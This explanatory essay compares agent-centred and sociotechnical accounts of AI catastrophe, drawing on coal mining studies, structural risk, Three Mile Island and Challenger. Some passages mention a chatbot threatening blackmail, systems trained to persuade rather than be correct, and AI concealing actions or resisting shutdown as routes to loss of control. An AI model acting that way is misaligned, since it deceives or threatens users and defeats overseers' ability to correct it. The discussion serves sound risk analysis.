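# Sociotechnical accounts of catastrophe without autonomous agents

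## Two ways of explaining how AI could cause a catastrophe

Researchers who think artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe disagree about how it would begin. Agent-centred accounts attribute it to an AI system that pursues a goal its makers did not want. Sociotechnical accounts attribute it to the combination of technology, people, organisations, rules and incentives, and do not require an AI with goals of its own. Sociologists developed sociotechnical explanations for industrial accidents long before anyone applied them to AI. The same event can often be explained in both ways.

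Suppose a storm brings down a transmission line on a cold evening. The software that balances the regional grid reroutes the power within a second, which overloads two lines in a neighboring region. Safety switches disconnect those lines, the software reroutes again, and a few minutes later several hundred thousand people have no electricity. Two engineers are watching from the control room, but by the time one of them finds the procedure for manual control, little of the grid is still running.

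One possible cause is the software's goal. Its developers wanted a steady supply across the whole network, but they trained it on something they could measure, the number of overloads inside their customer's territory. It became very good at keeping that number low, and that evening it did so by pushing overloads outside the territory. If this explanation is right, the developers need to fix the problem by choosing a better measure and testing the software harder before release.

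An investigator with different training would read the same logs and ask why only two engineers were on shift. The utility had bought the software to cut the night shift from six to two. The regulator fined companies for damaged transformers but ignored disturbances they passed to their neighbours. The neighbouring utility had bought the same product, so its grid failed in the same way. Drills for manual control had lapsed because nothing ever went wrong. On this reading, a better measure might have prevented the failure that evening, but the next storm would probably have caused one in some other way.

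### What a sociotechnical analysis looks for

The word "sociotechnical" comes from British coal mining. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on groups and organisations, was trying to find out why output in the newly nationalised mines had not kept pace with mechanisation. Eric Trist, one of the institute's founders, recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that the lead came from Ken Bamforth, a former miner on a fellowship there. Bamforth went back to his old colliery in Yorkshire and found small groups of men on a new seam who swapped jobs and shifts and largely supervised themselves. Elsewhere in the pit, miners used the usual "longwall" method, in which large teams worked a long face of coal, each man had one task, and supervisors had to coordinate the work.

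Trist and Bamforth published their study of the conventional longwall in 1951. They had to be careful because the regional coal board objected to any mention of the self-governing groups, which it thought would raise expectations it could not meet. *Socio-technical approach*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, traces the practice of treating a production unit as a socio-technical system to that study, although Trist's memoir dates the proposal itself to a 1950 paper. Engineers had been designing whatever organisation the machinery seemed to require and leaving others to repair morale afterwards. Trist argued that people and equipment had to be studied together, because results depended on how well they fitted.

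A later study, *Alternative Work Organizations* by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, gives figures for this idea. It compares two coal faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and the same set of jobs. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each paid separately for its own task. On the other, 41 men split a single pay note equally and rotated through the jobs. The conventional face ran for 12 weeks before it failed to complete a cycle of work, and it usually needed reinforcements to get that far. The shared face completed every cycle for 65 weeks. Absence was 20.0% on the conventional face and 8.2% on the shared one, and output was 67% and 95% of the estimated potential, respectively.

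The comparison covers only two coal faces, and part of the gap in output came from worse haulage at the conventional pit. The mechanism is more persuasive than the difference in output. Cutters were paid by the yard, so they did not mind leaving coal behind for the next group to dig out. The men who moved the conveyors left old roof supports lying in the cutters' path. Nobody objected to inheriting the extra work because they were paid for it, and a quarter of all time on the conventional face went on jobs that one group had made for another. None of the fourteen groups wanted the cycle to fall behind, but it was behind schedule at the end of 69% of filling shifts.

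So the analyst asks who gets paid for what, who inherits whose problems, and who has the authority to step outside a task when something goes wrong. The imagined utility that exports its overloads is much like the cutters. Trist wanted researchers to ask these questions about the work group, the whole organisation and society. His colleague Fred Emery wanted to reserve the word "sociotechnical" for organisations that depend directly on equipment for what they produce. Accounts of AI risk use it more loosely, and much of their analysis is at the level of society.

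### Autonomous operation and unwanted goals

The word "autonomous" causes a good deal of confusion. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can carry out complex tasks, use tools and pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". The definition doesn't specify whose goals these are. The report's glossary defines misalignment separately, as any tendency of an AI to act against people's intentions, values or norms. Grid software that runs all winter without human approval is autonomous, but it may still be doing exactly what its owners asked.

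A system can also be misaligned without having much autonomy. Bengio and colleagues describe an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and expose them. They class the chatbot as misaligned because nobody had intended this. But it was answering one person in a chat window, which is far from running anything unsupervised.

People who write about catastrophe "without autonomous agents" usually mean without AI systems that pursue unwanted goals. They need not deny that AI systems act for long stretches without human approval, so the existence of such systems doesn't refute their accounts. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, judged sustained autonomous operation not yet feasible. At that time, agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. As of late 2026, the best agents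 often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If anything, this strengthens the sociotechnical case, because an organisation that removes approval steps also removes chances to notice a mistake. Damage done by an unsupervised agent is not always evidence of an unwanted goal, since the agent may have faithfully followed a bad instruction.

Bengio and colleagues define misalignment broadly enough that some cases fit both kinds of explanation. One route to misalignment is "goal misspecification", where developers give a system an imperfect stand-in for what they want. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right without making the answers any more correct. By that standard, the grid software with its badly chosen measure is misaligned, and a defender of agent-centred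 accounts could fairly claim the blackout as an example. A sociologist would answer that people chose the measure, under pressures one can describe. The two kinds of explanation are easier to tell apart when a system conceals what it is doing or resists shutdown to keep pursuing the unwanted goal, because sociotechnical accounts do not rely on any such system.

### From accident to existential catastrophe

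How much the choice of explanation matters depends on how bad the outcome can get. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort AI risks by severity. They put local harms, such as regional power cuts, near the bottom because these affect thousands to hundreds of thousands of people. They call a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population over a wide area but still allows eventual recovery. In an existential catastrophe, recovery is impossible because humanity has gone extinct or permanently lost its ability to shape its future, for instance under a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove.

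The figure of a tenth is best taken loosely. Counting only deaths would exclude the 1918 influenza, one of Grey and Segerie's own examples, because the 50 to 100 million deaths they cite were roughly 3 to 6% of the people then alive. If everyone affected counts, a week without electronic payments in India and its neighbours would qualify, though most people there might be back to normal within a month. It is safer to define a catastrophe as harm on a very large scale from which society can still recover.

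An accident mostly needs scale to become a catastrophe. The failure has to spread, or strike in many places at once, before anyone can contain it. Evidence for this step therefore concerns how systems are connected, such as how many utilities run the same software and how much slack there is between them. The step from catastrophe to existential catastrophe adds permanence but may not add scale, since a lasting worldwide dictatorship could kill fewer people than a plague.

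Permanent damage is much harder to explain. After the imagined blackout, repair crews drive in from places that still have power. The damage can last forever only if no such places remain or something keeps preventing repair. In agent-centred accounts, that obstacle can be an AI system that works against the people trying to correct it. A sociotechnical account has to find the obstacle in institutions, or argue that the destruction is too severe for anyone to rebuild. Work cited by Grey and Segerie weakens the second argument, since it holds that a collapse with no later recovery is possible but extremely improbable.

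There is also less evidence about more severe outcomes. After an accident, a commission can spend two years examining the wreckage and interviewing witnesses. Grey and Segerie point out that an existential catastrophe would leave nobody able to learn from it. Claims about such a catastrophe therefore rest on theory and on extrapolation from smaller failures.

### Structural risk and the missing culprit

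By 2019, people usually divided the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone uses the technology to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories cover only the last step in the causal chain. They added a third category, structure, for how technology changes the situations people are in and how those situations shape the technology.

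Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is Europe's railways, which on one prominent reading helped to bring about the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, so even governments that saw themselves as defending their territory had reason to move early. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe see a similar possibility in AI that tracks missiles and submarines. A nuclear power that feared for its ability to retaliate might escalate early in a crisis, and the fighting need not involve an AI system.

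Explaining a harm as misuse or an accident assumes that changing one agent would have made it much less likely, for example if a criminal had lacked the means or an engineer had taken more care. Structural explanations start from the suspicion that the risk would have stayed about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the analogy of an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. In a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah draws the contrast in terms of blame. He says people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and hold Boeing responsible, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault.

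Some of the examples fit this better than others. The railways fit well if one accepts the history, which scholars still debate. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discuss the Uber test car that killed someone in early 2018, which fits less well because there are people one could name, and perhaps blame. By their account, the car detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive system would compare badly with competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. These structural pressures explain why competent engineers made that choice, and why others in their place might well have made it too.

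The result of the counterfactual test also depends on who counts as an agent. Replacing one engineer at Uber might change little, but giving the regulator more staff and a stricter rule might change a good deal. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept something close to this when they observe that countries usually deal with such pressures through regulation and legal liability. They worry more about competition between states, where no authority stands above the competitors. They quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who expected his country to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from their speed. A rival defence minister could sincerely say the same. So even when there is no culprit, some parties can still change the outcome, but several of them have to act together.

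*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later essay, warns that a category of risks in which structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries and would overlap with accidents and misuse. It is more useful to ask how structural causes contributed to any given failure, including one where someone is clearly to blame, than to treat them as a separate category.

### Loss of control and systemic risk

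Official documents have since adopted part of this. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They define systemic risks as those that arise from how AI changes human behaviour, organisational practices or social structures, rather than directly from what the systems can do, and they discuss jobs and human autonomy under this heading. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for the large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause, so the term can have nearly opposite meanings in EU law and in sociology.

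Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction. It covers scenarios in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They name three conditions for it: the system has the capabilities to undermine control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity, for example in critical settings such as energy grids. Misalignment can create this propensity and so make loss of control more likely, though a person could also direct a system to undermine control. Opportunity is a sociotechnical condition because it depends on who granted which permissions and under what commercial pressure.

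Bengio and colleagues also distinguish this active loss of control from a passive kind, in which societies rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that human control weakens, without any system having to evade anyone. Passive loss of control is the closest thing in their scheme to a sociotechnical route to its top level. It closely resembles what others call gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. They cover it in a footnote and a glossary entry and concentrate on the active kind. Elsewhere they concede that evidence is particularly sparse on how AI interacts with institutions such as finance and healthcare, where unexpected failures may occur.

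Few people on either side doubt that software and organisations can together cause a serious accident without a misaligned agent. They disagree about whether the two could also cause a catastrophe, or even an existential catastrophe, without an AI system that pursues goals nobody gave it.

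## Three Mile Island and the theory of normal accidents

One of the best-known sociological theories of accidents came out of the partial meltdown of Unit 2 at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still considers it the most serious accident in American commercial nuclear power. Charles Perrow, a sociologist of organisations, concluded from it that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents even if everyone involved tries hard to prevent them. Several researchers have since applied that conclusion to AI.

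### The accident, step by step

The plant had two separate loops of water. Water in the first loop ran through the reactor core under high pressure and carried heat to the second loop, where water turned to steam and drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer controlled the pressure in the first loop, and a relief valve on top of the tank let out steam if the pressure rose too far.

Shortly after 4 a.m., the pumps that supplied water to the second loop stopped. A crew had been clearing a blockage in the equipment that purifies this water, and some of the water had probably leaked into the air lines that worked the valves. The same leak had happened at least twice before. The turbine shut down automatically, and the reactor did the same eight seconds after the first pump failed. The operators knew this sequence and had trained for it. But nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor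 stops, so the core still needed cooling.

Three emergency pumps started, and an operator saw that they were running, but a closed valve on each of the two lines blocked the water. Two lights on the panel showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. Eight minutes passed before anyone found and opened the valves. The delay itself did little harm, but it distracted the crew from the relief valve, a much worse problem.

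The relief valve had opened as designed when the pressure rose. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. A light on the panel showed only that the power used to open the valve had gone off, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. In the first 100 minutes, the loop lost some 32,000 gallons of water, more than a third of its capacity, through the open valve and a drain line that the operators were using.

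The operators had no direct way to see whether water still covered the core. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation, so it had no water gauge. The operators judged the level from the pressurizer instead. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps began pouring about 1,000 gallons a minute into the loop, and the pressurizer kept filling. The operators had learned in training not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control. One of them, Edward Frederick, shut down one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. About a minute later, water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed water out of the core and up into the pressurizer, so the pressurizer reading kept rising while the core was losing water.

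Shortly after 5 a.m., the main coolant pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam along with the water. The operators switched them off to protect them, and this stopped the forced flow through the core. More than half of the core melted. At 6:22 someone closed a backup valve, which stopped the leak. Witnesses disagreed about whose idea this was. In the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001), Perrow credits someone who had just arrived and had not spent two hours misunderstanding the state of the plant.

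The operators had some clues that the relief valve was open. The pipe below it reached 285°F, and under one emergency procedure 200°F meant an open valve. But a small leak usually kept that pipe close to 200°F, and the shift supervisor attributed the reading to leftover heat. An alarm at 4:11 showed that water was collecting at the bottom of the reactor building. Pressure in the loop was also falling, which should have suggested a leak, but the crew had never seen it stay low while the pressurizer filled, at the plant or in a simulator. About 100 alarms went off within minutes, and Craig Faust, the other operator at the panel, later told investigators he would have liked to throw the panel away.

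Very little radiation escaped. The NRC estimates that the two million people living nearby received an average of about 1 millirem on top of the natural background, compared with about 6 for a chest X-ray. Investigators detected no effects on anyone's health.

### Perrow's theory

The presidential commission found that the major cause of the accident was "inappropriate operator action", according to a 1985 review of Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow, who had written a paper for the commission and then published *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), disagreed. He wrote in the book, "The system caused the accident, not the operators," a line quoted in the blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019). The operators had followed their training, and doing so made things worse.

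Perrow distinguishes two kinds of accident. In a component failure accident, a part fails and the damage follows in a way that people can understand, even if they can't stop it, as when a dam gives way at a weak point. In a system accident, or normal accident, two or more failures interact in a way that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot make sense of in time. *Accidents, Normal* counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four on its own. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued a week after the accident, lists six, so the count depends on how the events are divided. Perrow calls system accidents "normal" because he thinks that, though rare, they are unavoidable in certain systems.

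Two properties make a system prone to these accidents. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in unforeseen ways. Feedback loops add to it, as do single parts that serve several functions and instruments that give only indirect information, like the pressurizer gauge. The second property is tight coupling, or a lack of slack. Steps have to happen in a fixed order and without delay, and nobody can easily substitute one part or supply for another. Perrow placed industries on a grid according to these properties:

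| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport, continuous processing of drugs or bread | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, post offices | Universities, research firms, welfare agencies |

A university is full of unexpected interactions, but if a lecturer falls ill, someone else can take the class or the students can wait a week. A failure halfway along an assembly line is unlikely to interact with one near the end. A chemical plant, however, may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault can spread in a different direction from the flow of materials. Systems can also move on the grid. Air traffic control, for example, became more loosely coupled once rules on separation and narrow routes put more room between aircraft.

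Perrow thought tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling favours central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system. Complexity favours giving discretion to the people closest to the equipment, who may be the only ones able to work out what is going on. At Three Mile Island, operators responded quickly, as drilled, but wrongly. Letting each operator improvise would also have been risky, and Perrow saw no clear solution short of an expensive redesign.

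### Why more safety devices may not help

Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that adding alarms, backups and automatic shutdowns can create new kinds of accident because these precautions add complexity. A system of *n* parts contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 1,000 parts make 499,500 pairs, and ten extra safety devices would add another 10,045. If the original 1,000 parts stood in a line and each affected only the next, engineers would have just 999 links to check. Those parts also form about 166 million possible groups of three, and in Perrow's account, the accident at Three Mile Island required four failures.

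Most of these pairs will never interact, so the figures show how many interactions designers might have to rule out but are a poor guide to the probability of an accident. Safety equipment has, however, contributed to real accidents. One of Perrow's four failures was in a newly installed safety device, and tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown at Chernobyl. Safety equipment can also work but be too weak. When a gas leak killed thousands of people at the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984, a water spray meant to contain escaping gas reached about 100 feet, but the gas floated about 30 feet above that.

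However, a backup valve finally stopped the leak at Three Mile Island, and the containment building kept most of the radioactivity inside. So the arithmetic is a reason to ask what each new device connects to, but it isn't an argument against safety devices in general.

### Which technologies to abandon

If some accidents are unavoidable, the decision to keep a technology depends on how bad its accidents could be and how hard it would be to do without it. Perrow argued that society should abandon systems with extreme catastrophic potential, scale them back sharply, or redesign them to be more linear and more loosely coupled. He ranked nuclear power, nuclear weapons and genetic engineering highest for catastrophic potential, and chemical plants and ships with toxic cargoes somewhat lower, because their accidents would normally kill hundreds of bystanders rather than thousands or millions.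 He favored abandoning both nuclear power and nuclear weapons. He accepted that closing the power plants would seriously disrupt the economy, but pointed to solar power and safer coal plants as alternatives.

According to the 1985 review of *Normal Accidents*, the economics is vague, and Perrow himself called the weighing "impressionistic". Another criticism in the review is that he leaves out the victims of routine pollution. This omission is a problem for his comparison because coal does much of its harm through smoke during normal operation, so a ranking by accidents alone will tend to favour it.

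Perrow's catastrophes are also much smaller than those in debates about AI. For passengers, he set the threshold at 100 deaths, whereas Grey and Segerie's definition involves about a tenth of humanity. He came to think that even his kind of catastrophe was hard to produce. *Accidents, Normal* cites a US government calculation that American plants had 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as bad as Bhopal. None were, because other conditions were missing, such as wind in the wrong direction or a crowded neighbourhood with no warning. Complexity and coupling help explain why a system fails, but the size of the disaster depends on what the system contains and who is nearby.

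### Objections, and Leveson's alternative

Neither complexity nor coupling has a unit of measurement, and Perrow placed industries on his grid by judgement. An analyst who already knows that a plant has exploded may find it easy to call it complex. Even sympathetic readers disagree about which accidents qualify as system accidents. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) write in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* that Chernobyl unfolded very much as Perrow had outlined, but Perrow denied that it was a system accident. He also excluded Bhopal, the Challenger space shuttle and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, because in each case designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes.

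That leaves few famous cases, and Three Mile Island is an imperfect one. The leak that probably started the accident had happened before, and the crew had become used to high temperatures in the pipe below the relief valve. Perrow conceded that people throughout the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. If repairing known faults would have prevented this one, the case doesn't show that some accidents happen however hard people try.

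The theory is also hard to refute, since a plant without an accident may not have run for long enough. In 1985 the NRC estimated at least an even chance of an accident worse than Three Mile Island before 2005, but no American commercial plant had one. A single forecast is weak evidence, especially since the industry changed a great deal after 1979.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, takes Perrow's problem seriously but is more confident that people can manage it. She and her colleagues object to his ambiguous concepts and to a tendency to confuse reliability with safety. For example, the panel light at Three Mile Island was reliable, in that it correctly showed that the power had gone off, but it misled people about the valve. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a paper from Leveson's circle, proposes a systems approach. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the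 hazards, or states of the system, that could lead to them. The analyst then asks what should keep the system out of those states, including managers and regulators as well as valves. An accident counts as a failure of control over the whole system, even if no part has broken.

On this approach, the operators at Three Mile Island were supposed to keep the core under water, but they had no direct measurement of the water level and their training made them worry about a different hazard. People can improve both the instruments and the training. The NRC lists reforms made after the accident that a Leveson-style analysis might well have recommended, including better instruments, new operator training and at least two resident inspectors at each plant. High-reliability theorists, who study organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, are similarly hopeful about preventing accidents.

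Perrow had replies to much of this. He never claimed that most accidents were system accidents, so a short list of examples is what his theory predicts. Precursors don't refute the theory either, because the separate failures were familiar and only their combination was new. He was also suspicious of warnings that look obvious afterwards. Investigators who find certain conditions at a wrecked plant rarely check how many other plants run safely under the same conditions. Inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before a gas leak, then called it "an accident waiting to happen" shortly after the leak.

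His broader reply was that organisations will not reliably do what Leveson asks of them. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, he pointed to a long record of failed regulation and ignored warnings, and concluded that some complex systems are too dangerous to exist. This is a strong argument for caution, but it relies on ordinary negligence as much as on unforeseeable interactions, so someone could accept it without believing in normal accidents.

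### Applying the theory to AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, made one of the earlier attempts to apply Perrow's theory to AI. He argued that AI systems were opaque and often tightly coupled, and that they could act faster than the nuclear plants Perrow had studied. Operators might not recognise a near miss, so they would have fewer chances to learn from one. He also noted that monitoring software and automatic fail-safes add parts that can fail, and that people come to trust these safeguards too much. But he made an exception for uses such as criminal sentencing, where slow human institutions handle the output before it takes effect. Biased recommendations do harm there too, but officials have time to look for errors.

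Five years later, Bianchi and colleagues classified AI on Perrow's grid as complex but loosely coupled, because few systems at the time chained models together. They expected future systems to become more tightly coupled, like nuclear plants. They also added two properties to the framework: availability, since almost anyone can obtain a model, and incompleteness, since models often fail in settings that differ from their training. Perrow might have considered abandoning the technology, but they said that abandoning AI was "not an option" and suggested more modest measures, such as a confirmation screen between a language model and the controls of a car.

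Their placement on the coupling axis is out of date for many systems. Companies run teams of AI agents that hand work to one another and act on the results, sometimes with no person in between. If a coding agent's changes go live automatically, a mistake can reach customers before anyone reads it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that errors may spread faster among agents that are closely connected and very similar. Other deployments have plenty of slack. A lawyer can spend a day checking a draft contract, and a firm can often replace one model with another.

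Current deployments have several features of what Perrow called complex systems. Engineers cannot fully trace how a large model gets from input to output. Agents that run on the same model may share its blind spots, an example of what Perrow called a common-mode connection. *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks in companies' multi-agent systems, cites research in which information changed as agents passed it along. Testing a single agent can also miss how a group will behave. *The CASE Framework* (2026) describes experiments in which 24 to 200 language-model agents played repeated coordination games and developed collective biases that no agent had on its own.

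So the same model can belong in different cells of Perrow's grid, depending on what it connects to and who can stop it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular deployment has to describe the relevant interactions. Calling AI "complex" is too vague to predict anything. Leveson's approach requires that detail from the start, and Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, drew seven lessons from Leveson's field for preventing harm from AI.

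Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, go further in Leveson's direction. The title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, and AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy. They agree with Perrow that safe components do not guarantee a safe system, so a model that passes every benchmark may still be dangerous in use. But they argue that people usually knew about the hazards behind a disaster and did not act, because of commercial pressure, rushed schedules or a culture that punished bad news. They call it a misconception that disasters are freak results of unforeseeable interactions. They also argue that harm arises within particular systems of people and machines, and so reject talk of risk "from AI" as such.

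Silicon Valley Bank fits their argument well. An internal stress test showed that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates, and its risk department responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, losses tied to higher rates set off the run that destroyed the bank. Their example of a healthcare algorithm fits less well. Its developers used past spending to estimate how ill patients were, but Black patients in the US spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias but did not see that their measure was hiding it, which is closer to Perrow's unforeseen interaction than to a known hazard.

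Kroll and colleagues want critics inside AI companies to have real power over decisions. They point to the "error budgets" that large internet firms use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will accept, and delay new features if a service exceeds that limit. Executives can still overrule the delay, but doing so has consequences for them. It is hard to tell from the paper how much this would reduce serious accidents, because nearly all of its cases ended badly. Many companies rush their work and discourage bad news for years without a disaster, and Perrow's question about the plants that had A and B but no accident applies to them too.

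## Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Perrow did not count the disaster as a normal accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan tried to explain why engineers and managers who knew about the problem with the joint kept approving flights. She called the process the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept as normal what was once a warning by its own standards. Several writers now see the same process in companies that build AI.

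### Five years of damaged seals

Each booster was a stack of steel segments packed with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup for the first, and putty shielded them from the hot gas. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, expected gas to touch the rings. But tests from 1977 onwards showed that pressure bent the joint open, though the designers had expected it to close, and that the backup ring could then lose contact with the metal. An engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA responsible for the boosters, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". Staff at Marshall warned of "catastrophic failure" in a January 1978 memo. Thiokol thought the bending would cause no significant problems, and the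 basic design stayed the same.

The shuttle first flew in April 1981. After the second flight, that November, inspectors found that gas had burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring. This was the deepest erosion ever found on a primary ring between segments, yet managers did not mention it at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work and moved the joint to a stricter category, for parts whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so officials signed a waiver about a week before the next launch. Several of the managers involved still believed the backup would nearly always work.

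In February 1984 gas burned rings in two more joints. Thiokol calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. With this margin of about 5%, managers approved the next flight and accepted that more erosion might occur.

The leak test was making the damage worse. Before each launch, crews pumped air between the two rings, which could blow holes in the putty that then focused hot gas on the rings. When crews raised the pressure for the joint at the booster's nozzle from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56%. At 200 pounds it reached 88%. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol told the Commission that they had known about the connection, but at lower pressures the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing.

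The January 1985 flight was the coldest to that point, with the joints at 53°F. Gas got past the primary O-ring in two joints between segments and left soot. Thiokol concluded that cold had made this more likely, that the next flight could behave the same way, and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Its analysis filled 18 pages at one review, but by the top level of review it was a single chart that did not mention temperature.

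That summer, inspectors opened a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the primary ring had never sealed. It had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and the backup ring had eroded too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", a formal hold on flights until someone resolved the problem or justified going ahead. He then waived it for six flights in a row, and the two levels of management above him did not know the constraint existed.

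By then, some engineers at Thiokol were very worried. Roger Boisjoly wrote in July 1985 that a similar failure between segments could cost lives, and in October Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although a task force was still looking for a solution. Brian Russell had drafted the request, and when the Commission asked him why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff at Marshall marked the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, which Mulloy later called an error.

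### The night before the launch

On the evening of 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. Thiokol's engineers in Utah told NASA by teleconference that it should not launch with the rings below 53°F. According to testimony to the Commission, Mulloy disputed their reasoning. George Hardy, another manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol then asked to leave the line for five minutes and was gone for about thirty.

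Boisjoly and a colleague argued their case again with sketches and photographs. Jerry Mason, the senior manager in the room, then asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. Lund testified that the company normally had to show that a rocket was ready, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which the company could not do.

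Better statistics would have helped the engineers. The managers looked only at the flights with damaged rings, whose temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F in no obvious pattern. Across all 24 flights, the joints between segments had heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300.

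The shuttle's record of success was also much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If the probability of losing a shuttle is *p* on every flight, the probability of 24 safe flights is (1 − *p*)²⁴. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.117, so at 95% confidence 24 safe flights are consistent with a loss rate of up to about 12%. The 24th success lowered that limit only from 12.2% to 11.7%, and NASA would have needed 299 flights without a loss to get it below 1%. The true rate could have been far lower than 12%, but even at 4%, NASA would have had a 38% chance of reaching 24 flights without a loss.

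Even this calculation is generous, because it treats every flight as equally risky. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which a player who survives one round feels safer about the next.

### Vaughan's explanation

Vaughan first thought Challenger was an ordinary case of misconduct. She told Columbia Magazine (*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*) that the Commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers". She changed her mind in the National Archives, where she used the surviving records to trace decisions about the boosters from 1977 onwards.

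Vaughan found the same five steps repeatedly. Engineers saw a sign of danger, NASA officially recognised it as one, the engineers reviewed the evidence, NASA officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The problem was that each review compared new damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the limit could move far from the original design without anyone deciding to move it that far.

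*Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) describes how reasonable each step looked at the time. The shuttle was a new design, and engineers expected every flight to come back with something to repair. Damage to the O-rings appeared on one flight and not on the next, and engineers could usually identify and fix a local cause. NASA had also promised Congress frequent, economical flights, which left little time for a long investigation of a problem the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Following the procedures carefully reassured people that their conclusions were right.

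She uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure keeps people from understanding what others in it are doing, even if nobody hides anything. The shuttle had about 60 million parts, so senior managers could not check the analysis of each one and depended on summaries from the groups that did the work. One such summary was the one-page chart that left out temperature. On the night before the launch, a mute button similarly kept NASA's managers from knowing that engineers in Utah still objected, and kept the engineers from knowing that people at the other sites expected a cancellation.

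If Vaughan is right, managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. She argues that the actions the Commission called violations followed NASA's rules, and that all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the teleconference expecting further damage to the rings but no disaster. Harsher penalties would therefore have done little to deter them, since people who think they are behaving properly don't expect punishment. She still thinks organisations should hold individuals responsible.

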